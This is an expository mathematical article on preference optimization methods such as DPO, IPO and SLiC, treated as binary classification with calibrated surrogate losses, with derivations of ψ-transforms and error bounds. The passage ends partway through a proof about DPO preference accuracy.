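# Classification-Calibrated Surrogate Losses in Preference Optimization

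## How does learning from preferences become binary classification?

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons between responses. A person reads a prompt, such as a question or an article to summarize, and two candidate responses, then marks the better one. This mark is the preference label. Training on many labeled pairs makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response that people chose. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that relative judgments like these are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. One dataset in their experiments contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses and a label.

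Three well-known methods of this kind are Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) and Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC). Each reduces a labeled pair to a single number and minimizes a function of that number. Statisticians already knew all three functions as losses for binary classification, the task of sorting inputs into two classes. Explaining why they appear here requires a model of how people choose and the solution to an optimization problem.

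### From comparisons to rewards

Let $x$ be the prompt and $y_1, y_2$ the two responses. Raters disagree, so the label depends partly on who gives it. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines the preference probability $\eta(x,y_1,y_2)$ as the probability that a randomly chosen rater picks $y_1$ over $y_2$. If seven raters in ten would pick $y_1$, then $\eta = 0.7$, and a single label is like one flip of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7.

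A reward model is a function $r(x,y)$ that gives each response one number, higher for better responses. Connecting such numbers to labels takes an assumption about human choice. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort. It posits a latent reward $r^*$ such that

$$\eta(x,y_1,y_2)=\frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}+e^{r^*(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

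A reward gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means that 73% of raters choose the better response, and a gap of 3 means that 95% do. This mapping restricts which preferences people can have. For example, if response A beats B two to one and B beats C two to one, then A must beat C four to one, because odds multiply along a chain.

The formula depends only on differences between rewards. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all preferences unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level of $r^*$. Maximum likelihood fits a reward model $r$ by minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the winner of a pair and $y_l$ is the loser.

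### The KL-regularized objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older approach, fits a reward model in this way and then trains the language model against it. In this setting the language model goes by the name of policy, $\pi(y\mid x)$, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the same model after supervised fine-tuning on good examples, and aims for

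$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and $\beta>0$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference. Without this penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if it were unlike anything in the data and the reward model's score for it were badly wrong.

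This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right].$$

Now define

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where the normalizing constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In terms of $\pi_r$ the quantity to minimize is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)-\log Z(x)$. The second term does not involve $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only at $\pi=\pi_r$. So $\pi_r$ is the KL-regularized optimal policy for the reward $r$: the reference policy, with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$.

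Suppose two responses have reference probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and rewards 1 and 0, with $\beta=0.5$. The weights are $0.6\,e^{2}\approx 4.43$ and $0.4$, so $Z\approx 4.83$ and the optimal policy assigns the responses probabilities of about 0.917 and 0.083.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it sums over every possible response. RLHF therefore approximates $\pi_r$ with reinforcement learning, sampling and scoring responses during training.

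### Why the normalizing constant cancels

Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by reading the solution backwards. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi_r$ and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The intractable term is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone. Two responses to the same prompt share it, and subtraction removes it:

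$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_r(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right].$$

In the numerical example, the two log-ratios are about 0.424 and −1.576. Their difference is 2, and multiplying it by $\beta=0.5$ gives the reward gap of 1.

DPO puts the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi_r$ and treats $s_\theta=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as an implicit reward. Substituting it into the maximum-likelihood loss for reward models gives

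$$-\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big),$$

averaged over the dataset. Computing it takes the probabilities that two models assign to two texts, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

The derivation has two independent parts. The log-ratio form of the reward follows from the KL-regularized problem and holds for any reward. The Bradley-Terry model determines only the outer function, $-\log\sigma$. Someone who doubts Bradley-Terry can therefore keep the log-ratio form and replace $-\log\sigma$ with another loss.

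### The pair as input, the winner as label

In binary classification, a learner receives an input $z$ with a label $\ell\in\{-1,+1\}$, outputs a real number $u(z)$, and predicts the label by the sign of $u$. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, fit preference data to this scheme by taking the input to be the prompt $x$ with its two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and the label to be $+1$ if the first response won and $-1$ if the second did. The output is the difference between the responses' scores, $u=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$. In DPO, the score is the implicit reward.

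Multiplying the prediction by the label gives the reward margin, $m=\ell u$. When $y_1$ wins, $m=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$. When $y_2$ wins, the minus sign reverses the difference, so that in both cases

$$m=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l),$$

the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. A positive margin means that the model orders the pair as the rater did.

In preference data, unlike ordinary classification data, swapping the two responses flips the label, as Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make explicit in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. The swap also changes the sign of the score difference, so the margin, which is the product of the two, is the same whichever response comes first. Datasets often store the winner first. If the pairs are used as stored, every label is $+1$, and an unconstrained classifier could reach perfect accuracy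 by always predicting $+1$. A score difference cannot do this, because a positive output on $(y_1,y_2)$ forces a negative one on $(y_2,y_1)$. For the same reason, the classifier needs no intercept. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, describe DPO as a logistic regression with a fixed slope and zero bias.

The natural measure of error is the 0-1 ranking loss, which is 1 if the model orders a pair against its label and 0 if it agrees. It makes a poor training objective. As a function of the margin it is flat except for a jump at zero, so its gradient carries no information about which way to move. Classification has long worked around this with a surrogate loss $\phi(m)$, a more tractable function of the margin that the learner minimizes instead. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, carried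 the practice over to preferences in full generality: take any suitable $\phi$ from the classification literature, insert the DPO-type margin, which is $\beta$ times the difference between the two policy-to-reference log-ratios,

$$m=s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l),$$

and the result is a preference optimization method. They listed six candidates, three of which already had a counterpart in use.

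| Classification loss | $\phi(m)$ | Preference method | Behavior at large positive margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | DPO | keeps falling toward 0 |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | SLiC | exactly 0 from $m=1$ on |
| Squared | $(m-1)^2$ | IPO | rises again beyond $m=1$ |
| Exponential | $e^{-m}$ | none listed | keeps falling toward 0 |
| Truncated quadratic | $(\max(0,\,1-m))^2$ | none listed | exactly 0 from $m=1$ on |
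| Savage | $1/(1+e^{m})^2$ | none listed | keeps falling toward 0 |

The hinge loss comes from support vector machines and the exponential loss from the boosting algorithm AdaBoost. Tang and colleagues describe their family of losses as convex, but the Savage loss is not, because its second derivative is negative for margins below $-\log 2\approx-0.69$. It therefore flattens out on pairs that the model gets badly wrong, while the other five losses keep growing.

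Two rows need a gloss. The SLiC entry is a cleaned-up version of the original method. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, minimized

$$\max\big(0,\ \delta-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{target}}\mid x),$$

where $\delta$ is a margin and $y_{\text{target}}$ is a text for the model to imitate. No reference policy appears inside the hinge. Up to scale, that hinge is the one in the table with $\beta=1/\delta$ and a reference policy that gives every response equal probability, so the work of keeping the model near its starting point falls to the supervised second term. Liu and colleagues put the reference policy into the hinge and dropped the supervised term, which had brought no significant improvement in their final metric. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* also gives the name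 SLiC to this normalized version, which it describes, following Liu and colleagues, as a hinge-loss variation of DPO.

For IPO, the difference is only in notation. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write the loss as the squared distance between the log-ratio difference and $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the regularization parameter. The table's version, $(m-1)^2$, has its minimum where the log-ratio difference equals $1/\beta$. The two agree when $\tau=\beta/2$, so a $\tau$ from an IPO experiment must be doubled to compare it with $\beta$ in the table.

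### Minimizing over policies and over rewards

RLHF first finds a reward and then a policy. The methods in the table search for a policy straight away. Theorem 1 of Tang and colleagues states that the two routes arrive at the same place for every loss in the family. Let

$$L(r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\phi\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

be the loss of a reward function, and let the loss of a policy be that of its implicit reward, $L\big(\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)$. Then a policy minimizes the policy loss exactly when it is the KL-regularized optimal policy $\pi_r$ for some reward $r$ that minimizes $L$.

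The proof assumes that every response has positive probability under the reference policy, that rewards are finite, and that the policy class includes every policy that gives each response positive probability. It uses two observations.

1. The policy $\pi_r$ has the same loss as the reward $r$. Its implicit reward is $r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)$, which differs from $r$ by a term that depends only on the prompt, and $L$ depends only on differences between responses to one prompt.
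2. Every positive policy $\pi$ is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward. With $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ the product $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ is just $\pi$, which already sums to one, so $Z(x)=1$ and $\pi_r=\pi$.

Suppose now that $r$ minimizes $L$ but some policy $\pi'$ has a lower loss than $\pi_r$. By the definition of the policy loss, the implicit reward of $\pi'$ has that same lower loss, which contradicts the choice of $r$. Conversely, suppose $\pi$ minimizes the policy loss but some reward $r'$ has a lower loss than the implicit reward of $\pi$. By the first observation $\pi_{r'}$ then has a lower loss than $\pi$, again a contradiction. So the implicit reward of $\pi$ minimizes $L$, and by the second observation $\pi$ is the optimal policy for it. ∎

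Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove the logistic case by the same two-way argument, also without using the Bradley-Terry model, but they assume that a minimizer exists. This assumption fails if every rater picks $y_1$ over $y_2$, because the logistic loss keeps falling as the reward gap widens, so no finite reward minimizes it.

The proof assumes nothing about $\phi$, not even that it is convex or favors positive margins. Theorem 1 therefore holds even for $\phi(m)=(m+1)^2$, the squared loss with the sign of the margin reversed, although minimizing it trains the policy to favor rejected responses. Tang and colleagues exclude such losses with a separate condition, that $\phi$ slopes downward at zero. For convex losses, this condition is closely tied to calibration, the guarantee that minimizing the surrogate gets the sign of the prediction right.

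Theorem 1 therefore establishes that the policy is optimal for the reward the loss learns, but it doesn't specify which reward that is. The losses in the table can learn different rewards from the same preferences. With Bradley-Terry preferences, the logistic loss returns $r^*$ up to a constant, while the squared loss returns a score based on each response's average win rate.

### Order, probabilities, policy

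How good the chosen reward is depends on the goal. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds with true reward $r^*$. A trained policy might get three things right, each harder than the last.

The least demanding is the order of each pair: the score difference is positive when $\eta>1/2$ and negative when $\eta<1/2$. A learned score that orders every pair of responses as $r^*$ does is rank-preserving. Nishimori and colleagues show that this much is enough for the policy to earn a higher expected true reward than the reference, provided that the responses are not all equally good. A short calculation gives the reason. Let $w=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which averages to one under the reference policy. The gain in expected reward is the covariance of $w$ and $r^*$ under the reference,

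$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r^*]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a,b\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(w(a)-w(b))(r^*(a)-r^*(b))\big],$$

and if $w$ and $r^*$ order all responses alike, no term in the average is negative. The size of the gain is another matter, and it may be tiny.

Ordering a pair correctly also does not guarantee that the model is more likely to write the better response. Wills and colleagues stress that the sign of a DPO-type score difference depends on how the policy compares with the reference. If the reference gives a bad response probability 0.9 and a good one 0.1, a policy that changes these to 0.8 and 0.2 orders the pair correctly but still produces the bad response four times as often. Both responses can even become less likely. If the good one falls from 0.10 to 0.08 and the bad one from 0.10 to 0.02, the order is correct, but the lost probability has moved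 to other texts, which may be better or worse.

A stronger requirement is that the score difference give the correct preference probability $\eta$ for each pair. Doubling every reward preserves the order of every pair but makes these probabilities wrong. A true gap of 1 becomes 2, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 88% of raters prefer the higher-reward response, when only 73% do.

The strongest goal is the right policy, $\pi_{r^*}$, which is the KL-regularized optimum for the true reward at the chosen $\beta$. By the log-ratio identity, a policy that achieves it also gives the right probabilities, and therefore the right order. But the right probabilities do not guarantee the right policy, for two reasons. First, the scores can be on the wrong scale. A score difference of $2\eta-1$ determines $\eta$, but it is not the reward gap. In the earlier example, where the true gap is 1, the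 score difference is 0.46, and the resulting policy gives the better response probability 0.79 instead of the optimal 0.917. Second, the data may not compare every response. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a case with three responses in which the data only compare $y_1$ with $y_2$. The loss then fixes only the ratio of those two probabilities, so infinitely many policies minimize it, and they differ in how often they produce $y_3$.

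## What does it mean for a loss to be classification-calibrated?

A preference loss should at least order each pair correctly, and statisticians worked out in the early 2000s which losses do. Until then, most users of boosting and support vector machines had treated the convex surrogate as a computational convenience, since minimizing the 0-1 loss directly is typically NP-hard and minimizing a convex upper bound on it is often easy. Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, studied how much this substitution reduces accuracy. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, then found the weakest condition on the surrogate under which that reduction vanishes as training approaches its optimum.

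To isolate the effect of the loss, suppose that data are unlimited and that the model can be any function. For preferences, the model is then a function $f(x,y_1,y_2)$ that can assign any number to any pair of responses, which gives it more freedom than a model that scores each response separately.

### One pair at a time

Fix a prompt and two responses with preference probability $\eta$, and let $u$ be the model's output on this pair. With probability $\eta$ the first response wins and the margin is $u$. Otherwise the margin is $-u$. The expected loss on the pair is the conditional risk

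$$C_\eta(u)=\eta\,\phi(u)+(1-\eta)\,\phi(-u).$$

An unrestricted function can choose $u$ separately for every pair, so minimizing the total expected loss comes down to minimizing $C_\eta$ for each pair on its own. Let $H(\eta)$ be the lowest conditional risk over all outputs, and let $H^-(\eta)$ be the lowest one over outputs that are zero or have the wrong sign:

$$H(\eta)=\inf_{u}C_\eta(u),\qquad H^-(\eta)=\inf_{u\,(2\eta-1)\le 0}C_\eta(u).$$

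Bartlett and colleagues call $\phi$ classification-calibrated if $H^-(\eta)>H(\eta)$ for every $\eta\neq 1/2$. In other words, restricting the score to the wrong order always raises the lowest achievable conditional risk. Any minimizer of the conditional risk must therefore have the sign of $2\eta-1$. The definition uses infima because a minimizer may not exist, as with the logistic loss when all raters agree. It excludes $\eta=1/2$ because neither order is right there.

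For a pair with $\eta=0.7$, the conditional risk of the logistic loss is $\log 2\approx0.693$ at $u=0$ and higher at every negative output. Its minimum, 0.611, occurs at $u\approx0.85$, so minimizing the loss ranks this pair correctly. Minimizing the reversed squared loss $(m+1)^2$ ranks it incorrectly, because the conditional risk is lowest at $u=-0.4$.

### The slope at zero

Bartlett and colleagues prove that a convex loss is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and $\phi'(0)<0$, so we don't need to check every $\eta$ for convex losses.

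For example, if seven of ten raters prefer $y_1$ and the model outputs zero, raising the output slightly gives seven labels a small positive margin and three a small negative one. If $\phi$ has the same downward slope on both sides of zero, the loss on the seven labels falls by seven units for every three it rises on the others. Lowering the output slightly has the opposite effect, and convexity ensures that lowering it further never brings the total loss below its value at zero.

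To prove it, suppose that $\phi$ is convex and $\phi'(0)<0$. The slope of the conditional risk at zero is

$$C_\eta'(0)=\eta\,\phi'(0)-(1-\eta)\,\phi'(0)=(2\eta-1)\,\phi'(0).$$

Take $\eta>1/2$, since the other case is its mirror image. The slope is negative, so some small positive output costs less than $C_\eta(0)=\phi(0)$, and therefore $H(\eta)<\phi(0)$. A convex function lies above its tangents, so for every $u\le0$

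$$C_\eta(u)\ \ge\ \phi(0)+(2\eta-1)\,\phi'(0)\,u\ \ge\ \phi(0).$$

Hence $H^-(\eta)=\phi(0)>H(\eta)$, and the loss is calibrated.

Conversely, suppose that $\phi$ is convex and calibrated. A convex function has a slope on each side of every point. Let $a$ be the slope just to the left of zero and $b$ the slope just to the right, so that $a\le b$. For $\eta>1/2$, calibration requires some positive output to cost less than $\phi(0)$. By convexity the conditional risk must then already be falling as $u$ leaves zero to the right, which means

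$$\eta\,b-(1-\eta)\,a<0.$$

This holds for every $\eta>1/2$, and letting $\eta$ approach $1/2$ gives $b\le a$. So $a=b$, and $\phi$ is differentiable at zero. The inequality then reads $(2\eta-1)\phi'(0)<0$, which forces $\phi'(0)<0$. ∎

A convex loss that is not differentiable at zero can fail to be calibrated, as an example from Bartlett and colleagues shows. Their loss is $e^{-2m}$ for $m\le0$ and $e^{-m}$ for $m>0$. It is strictly convex and always decreasing, with slope −2 just left of zero and −1 just right. On a pair with $\eta=0.6$, a small positive output lowers the expected loss by $0.6\times1$ per unit on the majority's labels but raises it by $0.4\times2$ on the minority's. The best output is therefore exactly zero. The same is true for every pair with $\eta$ between 1/3 and 2/3, so a model that minimizes this loss perfectly still outputs a tie whenever the majority among raters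 is smaller than two to one.

This loss also lies above the 0-1 loss everywhere, so being an upper bound on the error is not enough to make a surrogate calibrated. Conversely, Bartlett and colleagues show that every calibrated loss becomes an upper bound on the 0-1 loss when multiplied by a suitable constant.

The five convex losses used or proposed for preference optimization are all classification-calibrated. Their slopes at zero are −1/2 for logistic, −1 for hinge and exponential, and −2 for squared and truncated quadratic. Tang and colleagues require $\phi'(0)<0$ of every loss in their family and link this requirement to the classification result, but they state that result for continuously differentiable losses, which excludes the hinge because it has a kink at $m=1$. The sharper criterion covers the hinge because it only rules out a kink at zero. This also explains why SLiC needs its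 positive margin $\delta$. With $\delta=0$ the hinge becomes $\max(0,-m)$, which has a kink at zero, and an output of zero then minimizes the conditional risk on every pair, even one with $\eta=0.99$.

The criterion does not cover the Savage loss, $1/(1+e^m)^2$, or the sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^m)$, because neither is convex. Checking whether they are calibrated requires working out the conditional risk directly.

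### From excess surrogate risk to excess errors

Calibration guarantees the correct order for each pair at the exact minimum of the surrogate loss, which no training run reaches. A useful guarantee has to bound how many pairs can still be misordered when the loss is close to that minimum.

Let $R(f)$ be the expected 0-1 ranking loss of $f$ and $R_\phi(f)$ its expected surrogate loss, with $R^*$ and $R_\phi^*$ for their lowest values over all functions. On a pair with $\eta=0.7$, the right order disagrees with 30% of labels and the wrong order with 70%, so misordering the pair costs 0.4. In general it costs $\theta=|2\eta-1|$, and getting the order right costs nothing extra. If a tie counts as the wrong order, then

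$$R(f)-R^*=\mathbb{E}\big[\theta\cdot\mathbf{1}\{f\text{ misorders the pair}\}\big].$$

The same mistake raises the surrogate loss by at least $H^-(\eta)-H(\eta)$. This gap depends on $\eta$ only through $\theta$, because swapping the two responses replaces $\eta$ with $1-\eta$ and changes nothing else. The ψ-transform of Bartlett and colleagues is the largest convex function $\psi$ that lies nowhere above

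$$\tilde\psi(\theta)=H^-\!\left(\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}\right)-H\!\left(\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}\right).$$

For all the losses considered here $\tilde\psi$ is already convex, so $\psi=\tilde\psi$. Their Theorem 1 states that for every nonnegative loss, every function $f$ and every distribution of pairs and labels,

$$\psi\big(R(f)-R^*\big)\ \le\ R_\phi(f)-R_\phi^*.$$

The proof takes one line. Let $\mathbf 1$ be the indicator that $f$ misorders the pair. Then

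$$\psi\big(\mathbb{E}[\theta\,\mathbf 1]\big)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[\psi(\theta\,\mathbf 1)\big]\ =\ \mathbb{E}\big[\psi(\theta)\,\mathbf 1\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[\big(H^-(\eta)-H(\eta)\big)\mathbf 1\big]\ \le\ R_\phi(f)-R_\phi^*.$$

The first inequality is Jensen's inequality applied to the convex function $\psi$. The equality holds because $\psi(0)=0$. The second inequality follows from the definition of $\psi$, and the third holds because the excess conditional risk is at least $H^--H$ for a misordered pair and at least zero for a correctly ordered one.

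No better bound can hold for all distributions. For any $\theta$ between 0 and 1, Bartlett and colleagues construct a distribution and a function whose excess 0-1 risk is exactly $\theta$ and whose excess surrogate risk is arbitrarily close to $\psi(\theta)$. They also show that calibration is equivalent to $\psi(\theta)>0$ for all $\theta>0$, and to the condition that, for every distribution, driving the surrogate risk to its minimum also drives the 0-1 risk to its minimum. So if a loss is not calibrated, minimizing it ever more closely leaves avoidable errors on some distribution, and such a distribution can be constructed from a single pair.

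Computing $\psi$ is easy because $H^-$ is known. For a convex calibrated loss, the tangent argument showed that the best output on the wrong side is zero, so

$$\psi(\theta)=\phi(0)-H\!\left(\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}\right).$$

For the hinge loss, the conditional risk is the straight line $1-(2\eta-1)u$ for outputs between −1 and 1, and it rises outside that range. Its lowest value is therefore $1-\theta$, at one end of the line, and $\psi(\theta)=\theta$. The conditional risk of the squared loss is

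$$C_\eta(u)=\big(u-(2\eta-1)\big)^2+1-\theta^2,$$

which gives $\psi(\theta)=\theta^2$. The truncated quadratic agrees with the squared loss between −1 and 1, where the minimum lies, and so has the same transform. For the exponential loss, the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means gives $\eta e^{-u}+(1-\eta)e^{u}\ge2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}=\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$, with equality at the best output.

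The remaining three losses are simpler in terms of $q=\sigma(u)$, the probability that a Bradley-Terry model would assign to the first response. The conditional logistic risk is $-\eta\log q-(1-\eta)\log(1-q)$. It is lowest at $q=\eta$, where it equals the entropy of a coin with bias $\eta$, so

$$\psi(\theta)=\tfrac12\big[(1+\theta)\log(1+\theta)+(1-\theta)\log(1-\theta)\big]\ \ge\ \tfrac{\theta^2}{2}.$$

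For the Savage loss, the conditional risk is $(q-\eta)^2+\eta(1-\eta)$. If $\eta>1/2$, a wrong or tied order means $q\le1/2$. Among these values, $q=1/2$ has the lowest risk, which exceeds the minimum by $(\eta-1/2)^2=\theta^2/4$. For the sigmoid loss, the conditional risk is $\eta-(2\eta-1)q$, which decreases toward its infimum of $1-\eta$ as $q$ approaches 1. No output attains this infimum. An output of zero has risk 1/2, so the gap is $\theta/2$. Both gaps are positive, so both losses are calibrated even though neither is convex.

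| Loss | $\phi(0)$ | ψ-transform | Excess 0-1 risk possible at excess surrogate risk $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge (SLiC) | 1 | $\theta$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| Squared (IPO) | 1 | $\theta^2$ | $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ |
| Truncated quadratic | 1 | $\theta^2$ | $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ |
| Exponential | 1 | $1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$ | $\sqrt{2\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2}$ |
| Logistic (DPO) | $\log 2$ | at least $\theta^2/2$ | at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ |
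| Savage | 1/4 | $\theta^2/4$ | $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ |
| Sigmoid | 1/2 | $\theta/2$ | $2\varepsilon$ |

Zhang had already proved bounds of this kind for convex losses. If constants $c>0$ and $s\ge1$ satisfy $|\eta-\tfrac12|^s\le c^s\,(\phi(0)-H(\eta))$ for every $\eta$, and the best output is positive whenever $\eta>1/2$, then the excess 0-1 risk is at most $2c\,\varepsilon^{1/s}$. He found $c=1/2$ and $s=1$ for the hinge loss, $c=1/2$ and $s=2$ for the two quadratic losses, and $c=1/\sqrt2$ and $s=2$ for the exponential and logistic losses. These constants reproduce the last column of the table, except for the small $\varepsilon^2$ correction for the exponential loss.

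Ingo Steinwart extended the approach in 2007 to targets other than the 0-1 loss, and the chapter *Surrogate Loss Functions* in his textbook with Andreas Christmann presents the general version. It centers on the calibration function, which is the smallest excess surrogate risk that an output can have on a given input if its excess target risk there is at least $\varepsilon$. When the target is the 0-1 loss and $\varepsilon\le\theta$, the calibration function is $\theta^2$ for the squared loss and $\theta$ for the hinge loss. For larger $\varepsilon$ it is infinite, because no output on that input has an excess target risk that large.

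### Linear and quadratic transforms

When the excess surrogate risk is small, a linear transform gives a much stronger guarantee than a quadratic one. An excess risk of 0.01 under the hinge loss guarantees at most one extra error per hundred comparisons. The same guarantee requires an excess risk of 0.0001 under the squared loss and about 0.00005 under the logistic loss.

The difference comes from pairs on which raters are almost evenly split. For such a pair, the best output under the squared loss is close to zero and the conditional risk is nearly flat around it, so moving the output to the wrong side of zero can raise the risk by as little as $\theta^2$. Under the hinge loss, the best output is 1 or −1 however close the vote is, and moving it to zero raises the risk by $\theta$.

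Only the shape of the transform $\psi$ matters in this comparison, because doubling a loss doubles $\psi$ without changing which model minimizes the loss. Bartlett and colleagues write the sigmoid loss as $1-\tanh(km)$, which has twice the range of $1/(1+e^m)$, so they find $\psi(\theta)=\theta$ instead of $\theta/2$.

The hinge is not necessarily the best loss. The ψ-transform converts an excess risk into a bound on extra errors, but how small an excess risk a model can reach also depends on the loss. Suppose that raters split 70 to 30 on every pair, and that a model outputs 0.4 or −0.4, always with the right sign. This model makes no avoidable errors. Its excess squared risk is zero, so the squared-loss bound allows no extra errors. Its excess hinge risk is $0.6\times0.4=0.24$, so the hinge bound allows 24 extra errors per hundred comparisons. If the model instead outputs 1 or −1 with the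 right sign, the excess risk is zero for the hinge and 0.36 for the squared loss, and the hinge gives the better guarantee. Which loss gives the better guarantee therefore depends partly on whether the model can more easily approximate a smooth function of $\eta$, as the squared loss requires, or one that jumps at $\eta=1/2$, as the hinge requires.

The quadratic bounds are also pessimistic when close votes are rare. Suppose that every pair has $\theta\ge0.4$, a split of at least 70 to 30. Because $\psi$ is convex and $\psi(0)=0$, the ratio $\psi(\theta)/\theta$ never decreases, and the proof of Theorem 1 then gives

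$$R(f)-R^*\ \le\ \frac{0.4}{\psi(0.4)}\,\big(R_\phi(f)-R_\phi^*\big).$$

The factor is 2.5 for the squared loss and about 4.9 for the logistic loss. An excess logistic risk of 0.001 then allows an excess error of 0.005, compared with 0.045 under the general bound. Bartlett and colleagues prove a graded version, assuming that the probability of $\eta$ being within $t$ of 1/2, but not equal to it, is at most a constant times $t^\kappa$. With a quadratic transform, the bound improves from order $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ to order $\varepsilon^{(1+\kappa)/(2+\kappa)}$, which approaches the linear rate as $\kappa$ grows. The bound for the hinge loss is already linear, so this condition does not improve it. It is hard to know to what extent the condition holds for preference data. Two responses sampled from the same model may often be about equally good, which would make close votes common.

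In *Are Loss Functions All the Same?*, Rosasco, De Vito and colleagues (2004) compared bounds on the error due to finite data and concluded that the hinge "appears to be the loss of choice" for classification. Its convergence rate was practically the same as that of the logistic loss and much better than that of the squared loss. But the comparison depends on how tight the upper bounds are. Lee, Bartlett and Williamson (1996) obtained faster rates for the squared loss than standard arguments give, provided that the set of candidate functions is convex. Bartlett and colleagues cite this result and generalize it to other strictly convex losses. Zhang objects to the hinge because its outputs cluster at 1 and −1, and so carry no reliable information about how strongly raters agree.

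### What a low DPO loss guarantees

Wills and colleagues apply this theory to DPO. They describe the calibration results as standard and claim as their own contribution the interpretation, that is, what the 0-1 risk means for a policy. Their measure is contextual preference accuracy (CPA), defined for any function $f$ of a prompt and two responses as

$$P(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\eta\,\mathbf 1\{f>0\}+(1-\eta)\,\mathbf 1\{f<0\}+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1\{f=0\}\Big].$$

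A model's accuracy is the share of fresh labels that agree with its order, with half credit for ties. The highest possible accuracy is $P^*=\mathbb{E}[\max(\eta,1-\eta)]$, which is below 1 whenever raters disagree. If every pair splits 70 to 30, no model can have an accuracy above 0.7.

Their Theorem 4 bounds the shortfall from this ceiling. With $\mathcal{L}(f)$ for the expected logistic loss and $\mathcal{L}^*$ for its lowest value over all functions,

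$$P^*-P(f)\ \le\ \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\mathcal{L}(f)-\mathcal{L}^*}.$$

The same constant follows from Zhang's theorem. Wills and colleagues prove the bound directly, and their proof shows what the excess logistic risk measures.

1. Consider one pair, with $q=\sigma(u)$. Subtracting the lowest conditional risk from the conditional risk leaves $$\eta\log\frac{\eta}{q}+(1-\eta)\log\frac{1-\eta}{1-q},$$ the KL divergence between a coin with bias $\eta$ and one with bias $q$. The excess logistic risk is thus the average divergence between the raters' true preference probabilities and the predicted ones.
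2. If the model misorders the pair, $q$ and $\eta$ lie on opposite sides of 1/2. The distance between them is then at least $|\eta-\tfrac12|$, so the loss of accuracy on this pair, $|2\eta-1|$, is at most $2|\eta-q|$. A tie loses half as much, and a correctly ordered pair loses nothing.
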